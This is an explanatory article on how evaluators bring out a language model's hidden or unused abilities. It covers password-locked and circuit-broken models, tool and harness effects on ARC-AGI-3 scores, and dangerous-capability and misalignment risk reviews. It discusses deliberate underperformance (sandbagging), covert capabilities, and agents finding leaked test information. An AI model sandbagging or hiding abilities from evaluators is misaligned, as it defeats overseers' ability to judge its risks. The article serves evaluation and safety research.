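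The maths result shows that the many-attempts test can miss an ability, because a locked model may fail hundreds of times at something it does easily with the right prompt. The last result shows that the carry-over test can miss abilities too, since an improvement can fail to spread even when the other abilities are intact. Success on these tests is therefore stronger evidence that an ability was already there than failure is that it was missing.

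Locked models may also be easier to unlock than models whose abilities are hidden for other reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model to do the task well with the password and badly without it at the same time, which may have made the ability easier to recover. In a small experiment, models that had the lock from the start of their training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had learned the task first.

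In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a stronger lock called *circuit-breaking*. An ordinary lock trains the model to give bad answers when the password is missing. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), circuit-breaking also trains the model's internal states to differ, so the ability is harder to bring back.

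Hofstätter and colleagues tested both kinds of lock on multiple-choice questions about weapons of mass destruction and on programming problems. On the multiple-choice questions, prompts could recover the hidden knowledge from both kinds of model, and combining methods helped. *Steering*, which changes a model's internal states while it runs, did not work there. On the programming problems, only further training recovered the circuit-broken models' ability. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have wrongly concluded that those models couldn't program.

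*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that researchers have found password-locked models easy to unlock, so a method that works on them may fail on a model with a better-hidden ability. It also warns that locking can damage a model, so if the model's score stays low, the knowledge may be gone. Testing the model with the password can rule this out.

### What a tool adds

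Tools complicate the question because they can let a model do things that no amount of prompting or training would make possible in text alone. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) gives two proofs of this.

One proof concerns a function whose outputs are random but fixed, so the only way to find an output is to look it up. If the output has *m* binary digits, a model without the lookup tool has a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of guessing it, or about one in a million for 20 digits. A model with the tool gets the output from a single call. The proof is sound but shows little about reasoning, because the tool provides information that nobody could work out.

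The other proof is closer to long multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi. It sets a limit, *B*, on the total number of tokens, and asks which methods a model can carry out within it:

1. A model with a tool can still use any method that works in text, by not calling the tool.
2. If a method repeats a step *n* times, carrying it out in text takes more tokens as *n* grows. A program that repeats the step stays about the same length.
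3. For any limit *B*, there is therefore some *n* at which the text no longer fits but the program does.

Lin and Xu limited their own models to 16,384 tokens per answer. If checking one number took ten tokens, a model could check about 1,600 numbers in text, whereas it could check ten million with a short Python loop.

The proof has limits. The total includes the tool's input and output, so the tool saves tokens only when both are fairly short. If an interpreter returned all 32,767 moves for a 15-disk tower, the list would take up as much room as if the model had written it. The proof also compares methods rather than problems, so a problem that is too long for one method may still be solvable by another. A model without tools can't add up the first ten million whole numbers one by one, but it can use the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Finally, the proof's first step assumes that a model will not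 use the tool when it doesn't help. Gemini 3 Pro didn't do this on easy maths problems, where access to an interpreter lowered its accuracy.

Lin and Xu therefore also ran an experiment, training Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning with a Python interpreter and giving it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. The trained model solved 15.4% of the set that Qwen3-8B had failed to solve in text, and failed on only 1.8% that Qwen3-8B had solved. Unlike the models that Yue and colleagues tested, it stayed ahead of the text-only model at every number of attempts up to 256. It also led by about nine percentage points on the most abstract problems, which don't reduce to a standard calculation.

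The pass@*k* comparison appears to be with the original Qwen3-8B, so the model with the tool had also received more training. That training probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because reinforcement learning without tools has usually added few problems to those a model can solve when given many attempts. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tool from that of the training.

The benefit also depends on the task. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied models that work with images as well as text, and found that access to tools did not consistently increase the number of problems they solved or reduce the number of tokens they used. Lin and Xu's proof shows that a tool *can* extend what a model does, but a given model may gain nothing from a given tool.

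### Whose ability is it?

Lin and Xu define a tool-using model as a pair of a language model and a tool. In their first proof, the language model is the same with or without the tool, so the proof shows that the pair can do more than the language model alone, but not that the language model has gained anything.

The model also deserves some of the credit, because a Python interpreter can't solve a competition problem until someone gives it a program. In one of Lin and Xu's examples, the model turned a geometry problem into an equation, then wrote code that searched through pairs of whole numbers for solutions. Without the interpreter, the model would still have found the equation but couldn't realistically have done the search. It seems fair to credit the model with the equation and the program, and the model and interpreter together with the answer. This also fits the conditional analysis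 of ability, which can treat the interpreter as one of the conditions under which the model works.

Training a model to use tools can change both its ability to write a useful program and its tendency to run one. Mai and colleagues gave their models no lessons in Python and rewarded them only for right answers, but the models were already writing some code when training began. By the information and many-attempts tests, they had most of their programming ability from the start, although practice probably improved it.

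Training is more likely to have created the tendency to use the interpreter. The models trained with an interpreter came to rely on it, while a similar model trained without one hardly used it in the test. The carry-over test could distinguish a general readiness to use tools from a habit of writing Python for maths problems, but this experiment can't, because the models had the same interpreter in training and testing.

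## What does a score mean when the test supplies or withholds tools?

A model that relies on a code interpreter will do worse on a test that doesn't provide one, so benchmark organisers have to decide which tools to give the models they test. Their decision can move a score by tens of percentage points. The best-documented case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, aims to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

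### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the later levels combine rules from the earlier ones. According to the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games and kept 110 private. It uses half of the private games, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models.

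A player's score depends on how many actions they take. If a roughly median human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, the model earns (*h*/*a*)² for that level, with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human. A model that takes ten times as many actions as the human earns 1% for the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels make up 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the score, in that order.

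Suppose a model matches the human's action count on level 1, takes twice as many actions on levels 2 and 3, and never finishes level 4. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, although it completed three of the five levels.

Reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. A model with a code interpreter could try a thousand moves in its own simulation of the game and play only the best one, with no penalty for the simulated moves. For scoring purposes, the cost *c* in the decision rule for tool calls would be zero.

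At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that finished at human pace only the first level of each five-level game would have scored about 6.7%.

### Why ARC Prize kept harnesses out

The foundation tested these models without tools and gave them all the same short prompt, which told them they were playing a game and should try to win. It calls this testing without a harness, though some software still had to pass the grids to the model and the moves to the game. It banned harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 from its official leaderboard and put their scores on a separate leaderboard for self-reported results.

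The foundation argues that a hand-built harness measures the intelligence of the people who designed it. As an extreme example, it published a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying recorded human games. The greater danger is a harness that looks general but contains strategies its designers worked out by studying the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that models had already effectively solved the two earlier ARC benchmarks, largely thanks to such additions.

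To test the argument, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then ran them on the whole public set. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

This shows that a harness can transform a model's results on one game and do nothing on another. The foundation also concludes that gains on games the designers have seen don't carry over to unseen ones, but the evidence for that is weaker. TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers worked from, so the 97.1% was a success on an unseen game. The gain also may not be due entirely to the designers' cleverness. ARC Prize later compared the Duke harness to one in which the model plays by writing and running Python, a general tool that wasn't invented for these games.

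Chollet designed the benchmark around the view that a general intelligence needs no special preparation. A person can walk into the testing centre without a briefing, a strategy guide or a computer, and learn the game by playing it. The technical report says that future AGI systems won't need task-specific "handholding" either. On this view, a model that plays well only after an engineer tells it how to approach such games hasn't shown the ability the test is meant to measure, even if the engineer mentions no particular game.

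### Two settings that tripled a score

A person in a testing centre remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, which weakens the comparison with a model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official test had prevented the company's models from doing the same.

GPT-5.6 Sol reasons privately before each move. The official harness discarded that reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most 42 grids, even at one character per cell.

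OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from move to move, and instead of deleting old messages it used *compaction*, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The model still had no tools and no advice on how to play. The result is therefore hard to dismiss as clever harness design. However, OpenAI ran the test on its own model and didn't report how much each setting contributed.

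The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The comparison is unreliable because OpenAI used the public games, while the figure for Opus 5 appears to come from the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score on the semi-private set was 7.8%.

The Decoder also reports that Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point in his reply. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings open to every customer that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3". Using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less fair, but he considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

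### One model, two scores

The foundation now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses the memory features of the model's own developer, such as preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026, reports these scores on the semi-private games:

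| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter. That fits OpenAI's explanation of the earlier results, which is that a model that has lost its previous thoughts must work the game out again before each move. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so the fuller record of play probably accounts for most of its advantage.

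The higher score spread more widely than the lower one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with 99.9%. TNW admits that its early coverage compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a huge jump in under two months and one that the adapter can't account for. The foundation called Astra a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

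By December the choice of harness affected which model came first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. The middle column below gives the Standard harness scores from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's 4 December announcement.

| Model | Standard harness | Score on the results page |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
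| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the results page, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon almost ties with Fable in one column and trails it by 31 points in the other. The higher scores on the results page matter more to a buyer who will use a model through its developer's own software. The Standard scores are better evidence of how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down. Neither set measures "the model alone", because what counts as part of the model depends on what the testers hold fixed.

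### Memory, tools and strategy

People on both sides of this dispute use the word "harness" for very different kinds of help. A harness can supply *memory*, meaning a record of what the model has seen, done and thought. It can supply *tools*, such as a Python interpreter. Or it can supply a *strategy*, meaning advice on how to approach the task. Four results for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games show how much these can add:

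| Harness | What it supplied | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's original | Recent grids, moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's settings | Better memory | 38.3% |
| NVIDIA's OO Agents | Memory, Python and a 50-line guide | 85.1% |
| Schema | Memory, Python and a detailed strategy | 95.4% |

The 85.1% comes from *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), which warns that its budget differed from ARC Prize's. Schema's score comes from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues. They reran every game on which the model had scored below 80 at maximum effort and kept the better result, which raises the average. The differences between the rows are therefore only a rough guide to how much each kind of help raises the score. Tools and advice also both changed between the second and third rows.

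Schema has the model play like a physicist. The model decides which parts of the grid are objects, writes the rules of the game as a program, and checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far. It revises the program when a prediction is wrong and uses it to plan moves when the predictions hold.

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, had used a similar approach with the older GPT-5.5, which scored 58.1% and completely solved 15 of the 25 public games. On the official test, the same model scored 0.4%. Rodionov included nothing about any particular game in the prompts or code, but did give the model a strategy for this kind of test, which was to maintain a program that represents the game's rules, simplify it and plan with it.

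Rodionov's paper also notes that a coding agent with broad access to a computer may find information it isn't supposed to have. Earlier versions of the paper's harness were vulnerable to this. Turning on an interpreter can therefore raise a score because the model has found a leak, so the tester has to check what else the tool can reach.

ARC Prize's objection is strongest against supplying a strategy, because working out how to approach an unfamiliar game is much of what the test measures. It is weakest against supplying memory, because the human players could use theirs. Tools fall somewhere between, because a model with Python has a computer, which the human players lacked, but still has to decide what to compute.

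### What a model could make for itself

A model can't recover reasoning that the harness has deleted, but it can write notes where the harness will keep them. The original prompt told models that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn, but not that their private reasoning would be deleted. A model that worked this out could have put its full plan in the reply. Noticing this limit and writing notes to get around it is much like noticing that a multiplication is too long to do in text and calling a calculator.

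GPT-6 Astra may have done something similar. ARC Prize observed it turning games into compact logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the game and plan its actions. Notes like these would be particularly useful with the Standard harness. But Astra is a stronger model than GPT-5.6 Sol in many ways, so we can't attribute its higher score to better notes.

A model can't use an interpreter that nobody has connected. Once it has one, it can write programs to serve as more specialised tools, and some evidence suggests this works better than having people build them. Tufa Labs won the ARC Prize Foundation's first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize in summer 2026 with The Duck, a harness in which a fairly small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, plays by writing and running Python. The team told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had made the model perform worse and that letting it improvise worked better.

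One likely reason is that a hand-made tool contains its designer's assumptions. A function that finds the player's piece is useless, or misleading, in a game that has no such piece. The evidence is thin, because ARC Prize's account gives no scores for the comparison, and The Duck itself includes a ready-made tool for zooming in on regions of the grid. The third-placed entry is consistent with Tufa's experience, since its best run had all its extra machinery switched off, but the second-placed entry used hand-written rules about where to click. Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal.

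The strategy is the part we can most reasonably expect a capable model to supply. *PRO-LONG* (2026) describes a minimal harness that gives a coding agent the complete log of its game and lets it search the log with code. In one game, Claude Fable 5 coded a simulator, replayed its recorded actions through it with a Python script, compared the predicted grids with the real ones, and revised a rule. This is close to the method that *Schema* (2026) prescribes, and *Schema* notes that agents using PRO-LONG sometimes build such simulators and plan with them.

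*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that code has an advantage over written notes because an agent can run a rule written as a script against the whole history, and a mismatch shows that the rule is wrong. The agents in that study used PRO-LONG's loop with a prompt that listed the available actions but didn't include what they did or the fact that the game had a goal.

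NVIDIA's result also suggests that strong models need less guidance than designers tend to give them. The company's previous system used six specialised agents, 1,821 lines of role instructions and a 4,690-line checking program. The new one used a single agent and a 50-line guide, although general features of the software replaced some of the discarded code. ARC Prize had predicted something like this in its technical report, which said that the best general ideas would move from external harnesses into the models. Chain of thought had already made that move, starting as a prompting method and becoming part of how OpenAI's o1 worked.

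Some systems go further and revise their own harness. *Schema* mentions the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own agent code, and Prime Agent, which updates its prompts, memories and skills. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found clear benefits from revising the harness automatically on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games chosen because they are unfamiliar and hard for current agents.

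Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, tested this more directly. In each run, a model wrote a complete harness, used it to play five games, and then revised the whole program twice. Across 27 runs, the finished harnesses scored anywhere from zero to nearly the maximum, so models can sometimes build what engineers had been building for them. But the revisions didn't reliably help on other games, and some damaged the harness's existing abilities. Lehmann and Vahdati also told the models to build and improve a harness, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have seen the need for one.

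### Three scores instead of one

None of these results separates a model's ability to use a tool from its readiness to choose one. To do that, a tester can run the same model on the same questions under three conditions, with the same memory and token limits each time:

1. **Tools off.** The model has no interpreter.
2. **Tools on, no hint.** The interpreter is on the list of tools that the model may use, but nothing in the request suggests using it.
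3. **Tools on, with an instruction.** The request tells the model to use the interpreter.

Suppose a model scores 40% without the interpreter, 55% when it can choose whether to use it, and 85% when told to use it. The interpreter can add 45 points, but the model gains only 15 of them when left to choose. It loses the other 30 by not choosing the tool. Reporting only the 40% would leave out most of what the model can do, while the 85% alone would hide that users have to tell the model to use the interpreter to get that score.

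Other patterns would mean other things:

| Tools off | On, no hint | On, told | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | 85% | The model can use the tool but often doesn't choose it |
| 40% | 84% | 85% | The model chooses the tool when it helps |
| 40% | 40% | 85% | The model uses the tool only when told, like Model C |
| 40% | 41% | 42% | The tool doesn't help, or the model can't use it well or ignores the instruction |

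The tester also needs to record the tool calls. Suppose the model with scores of 40%, 55% and 85% used the interpreter on a third of the questions. Picking that third at random would have gained it a third of the 45 points, or 15, which would bring it to the same 55%, so its choices would be no better than chance. If every call had gone to a question that it would otherwise have got wrong and could get right with Python, it would have scored about 73%. A model could also score 55% by calling the tool on far fewer questions and choosing them well. That model can recognise some of its limits but uses the tool too rarely.

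Telling a model to "use Python" can change more than its choice of tool. The instruction may also lead the model to plan more carefully, or to write a poor program, as it did with GPT-4o on Game 24. The model's score under such an instruction is therefore an estimate of what it can do with the tool, and a better prompt might raise it.

The test also needs enough questions. With a different set of 100 questions in each condition, the gap between 55% and 85% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Asking the model the same questions in every condition usually makes the estimate more precise, and shows which answers the instruction improved or made worse.

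Wu and colleagues came close to this design when they tested GPT-5.5 with web search, and the model's three scores were almost the same. ARC-AGI-3 is no longer well suited to this comparison for the strongest models, because GPT-6.2 Astra already scores 100% with better memory and an interpreter could not raise its score.

### What benchmarks report

ARC Prize's harnesses differ in how they handle memory, so its two scores don't measure the effect of tools. According to ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, the foundation leaves tools such as Python off unless it declares otherwise, and never enables web search because a search could leak the private games. The technical report acknowledges that a company could run its own tools behind the interface that testers use, where outsiders couldn't see them. A score "without tools" for a commercial model therefore means only that the tester didn't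 supply any.

The policy has also changed and now calls the public games harder than the semi-private set, while the technical report calls them easier than the private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did better on the public games, which is consistent with the technical report. Until this is clearer, the difference between a harness's public score and an official semi-private score can't be taken as the effect of the harness.

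Evaluators increasingly agree that a score should be reported with its test conditions. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends stating the harness, the tools, the budget and the claim that the test is meant to support. It also recommends comparing models on a shared set-up, but measuring what a model can do with the strongest set-up that a capable user would reasonably build. On this view, the Standard and Provider Adapter scores measure different things, and it is a mistake to quote one as if it were the other.

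*Entries for August 24, 2026* (2026), a blog post, proposes running every benchmark on at least two harnesses, including a standard one and the one the developer trained the model to use. Testers would then publish a measure of how much the score depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two ARC Prize harnesses differed by 37 points, and Claude Fable 5.2's differed by about 17. Results from only one harness would not show that GPT-6 Astra's score depended more on the choice of harness.

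Under these proposals, readers would know whether a model had a tool. But the proposals don't include running the model both with and without an instruction to use it, so a score "with tools" can still come from a model that used Python without being told or from one that used it only on request. Cost is one obstacle to running more conditions. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on a single run of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness, and it would have to pay for each further condition. The extra runs would be far cheaper on a set of short questions.

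## Why does unused ability matter for safety evaluations?

Underrating a model is more serious in a *dangerous-capability evaluation* than in a puzzle-game benchmark, where the worst result may be that a customer buys the wrong product. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

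In these tests, we can learn more from a success than from a failure. If a model breaks into a well-protected test network, it has the skill to do so, unless it had memorised the solution or got lucky. If it fails, it may lack the skill, but it may also have lacked a tool, or had the right tool and not used it. An attacker with the same model could supply the tool or tell the model to use it.

### From a failed test to a safe model

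A developer who infers from failed tests that a model is safe relies on an argument like this:

1. The model failed the test tasks.
2. Causing the harm would be at least as hard as the test tasks.
3. *The evaluators brought out about as much of the model's ability as anyone will once the model is in use.*
4. So the model can't cause the harm or help anyone else to cause it.

Only the premise in italics depends on elicitation. Without that premise, the failures show only what the model did in one set-up.

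Let *s*(*e*) be the model's success rate under elicitation *e*, and let *E* be all the combinations of prompts, tools and training that people might realistically apply to it. For safety, the figure that matters is the highest success rate anywhere in *E*. An evaluator who tries one set-up, *e*₀, learns only that

max *s*(*e*) ≥ *s*(*e*₀).

This gives the evaluator a minimum when they need a maximum. Evaluators usually add a safety margin, *m*, and assume that the highest success rate is at most *s*(*e*₀) + *m*. But the test doesn't show how large *m* should be.

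Repeating the test doesn't solve this problem. If a model fails all 20 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 14%. After 300 failures in a row, that limit drops to about 1%. Both figures apply only to the set-up the evaluator used. Model B, which never calls its interpreter, could fail thousands of multiplications in a row and still succeed once an engineer changed the harness.

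Failing to use an ability is different from deliberately doing badly to hide it. Deliberate underperformance threatens the elicitation premise more, because the model may also resist evaluators' attempts to bring the ability out. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded, after an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning, that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming.

### How much can evaluators miss?

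Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure this in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed published techniques for improving a model after its main training, including tools, prompts, agent harnesses, better training examples and ways of choosing among several answers. To compare gains on different benchmarks, they converted each one into training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* reaches a score with the technique, and a model without it would need compute *C*′ to match that score, the *compute-equivalent gain* is *C*′/*C*.

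Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and several had a gain above 20. Four of them show how much the costs varied:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost per answer, compared with the plain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | The same |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
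| LATS, an agent harness | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The Toolformer figure comes from its wins over GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute. The low costs matter for safety because many people can afford them. The compute to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and fine-tuning at 0.01% of that would cost $5,000. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety buffer, which means introducing safeguards before a model reaches the level of ability considered dangerous.

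The figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and warn against relying on any single estimate. A calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, whereas more training tends to improve a model at most things. Researchers also tend to present a new technique on tasks where it works well, which probably inflates the typical gain. Developers have since built chain of thought and tool use into their models, so adding them should improve a current model much less than it did in 2023.

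METR (2024) measured the gap directly on 195 tasks, ranging from repairing a faulty server to answering hard science questions. It gave several versions of GPT-4 the same simple harness with Python and a command line. The base model completed 5% of the tasks, and the June 2023 release completed 30%. That gain was about the same as the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's work. It added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and had the model propose eight actions at every step while a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best. The score rose from 30% to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model, so a poor choice of harness can also hide ability.

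The experiment suggests that testing a base model before further training reveals very little about the eventual product, and that once a developer has trained a model well for agent work, outsiders can't easily add much more. The second conclusion is less certain because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service and didn't try several obvious techniques. The tasks also weren't chosen to test dangerous skills, and a developer may have done less to bring out those skills than useful ones, leaving more for an attacker to bring out.

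Large gaps still occur with current models, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. The scores come from games, so we can't use them to estimate how much ability a test of hacking or biology would miss, but reaching the higher score took no special skill.

### Which failures should count?

METR also published guidelines for evaluators who want to find out what a model could do with a moderate amount of extra work. METR (2024) recommends giving the model good tools and some training in how to use them, then working out why it still fails. The guidelines sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them:

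- *Spurious failures* have a simple fix that works nearly everywhere. Examples are a refusal on ethical grounds, a bug that cuts off the instructions, and a habit of using only a few of the available tools when they suit the task badly. Evaluators should fix these or count the attempt as a success.
- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The model may misunderstand a technical concept, or make a mistake in mental arithmetic that it can't avoid doing.
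- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause trouble on other tasks. METR's examples include doing arithmetic mentally when code would do it, and guessing a fact instead of looking it up.

Most failures to use a tool without being told are therefore tradeoffs. An instruction to use code for everything would help with long multiplication, but it didn't help GPT-4o with Game 24. METR lets evaluators either correct such failures during the test, or try to fix the habit on practice tasks and count any failures that remain as real.

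The choice of which failures to correct for can change the result considerably. Suppose a model fails 10 of 20 tasks: two because it refuses, three because it does sums without its interpreter, and five because it gets the science wrong. Its raw score is 50%. If it succeeds at the two refused tasks once the refusals are removed, its score rises to 60%. Correcting the sums as well raises it to 75%, but if the evaluators have tried and failed to get the model to use its interpreter, under the guidelines they can report 60%.

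The 75% figure is the better estimate for a test of misuse, because an attacker who notices the wrong sums can tell the model to use Python. The 60% figure is a better guide to what the model would do without supervision.

METR describes the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. They include a useful check on whether an evaluation has brought out the model's abilities. The evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's score dramatically, and ideally another team then tries to do so. METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability is known in advance.

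### What developers have promised

The European Union published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include extra computing time, tools, better harnesses and fine-tuning. At a minimum, this elicitation should match what the relevant attackers could do and the tools the model is expected to have in use. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

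The leading companies' policies contained similar promises in 2025. Tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework were meant to measure the full ability an attacker could extract from a model. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described testing models with the kinds of harness and other additions people were likely to build around them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for evidence that researchers with resources comparable to a realistic attacker's could not get dangerous help from the model.

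All these standards leave so much to judgement that two evaluators could disagree about what a realistic attacker can do and both comply. A promise to test thoroughly also doesn't commit a company to any particular response to what it finds. Anthropic has since adopted a third version of its policy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that this version drops the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

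### When "it can't" is the main reassurance

A developer can argue in three ways that a model won't cause a catastrophe: it isn't able to, it isn't inclined to, or safeguards would stop it. In practice, developers have relied heavily on the first argument.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act on aims their developer didn't intend. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being caught. The first limitation it lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

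In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right about the level of risk. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, rather than that alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

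If the elicitation premise is false, this conclusion loses its main support. Jurkovic and colleagues can't rule that out, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, in a review they describe as relatively lightweight, and didn't test whether a better harness or more training would bring out more ability. Even a perfect measurement would reassure us only for a while, since the next model will probably be more capable.

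METR had relied partly on a model's limited ability before, when it agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and found the evidence inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research.

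If nobody reports that a model on sale has automated a field of research, that is useful evidence that it can't. A great many people try prompts and harnesses that no evaluator thought of, and someone who succeeded would have good reasons to say so. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about misuse, which people have good reasons to hide. This kind of evidence also comes too late to inform the decision to release a model, and it doesn't exist for a model that only the developer's staff can use.

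The argument from failed tests also works only if the model fails. According to a blog post on the same report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the top for the tests to reveal any limit. METR (2026) reports that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. In this benchmark, agents recreate complex programs without seeing their code. In a later METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these abilities are becoming more difficult to measure.

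A developer in this position needs harder tests or a different argument. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

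### How much elicitation is enough?

Evaluators need to bring out at least as much of a model's ability as the people and situations it meets in use will bring out. They can't try every method, and this standard doesn't require them to. How to meet it depends on where the danger comes from.

If the danger is a human attacker, a *red team* of testers can play that role. The result is reassuring if the team has more skill, time and computing power than the people it represents. A hundred full-time specialists could reasonably stand in for one person planning an attack alone, but not for everyone who might download an open model, because that group is far larger and will still be inventing new harnesses years later. A developer that keeps the model on its own secure servers can repeat the tests as methods improve and restrict access when the results get worse. It can no longer restrict access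 after publishing the weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained network.

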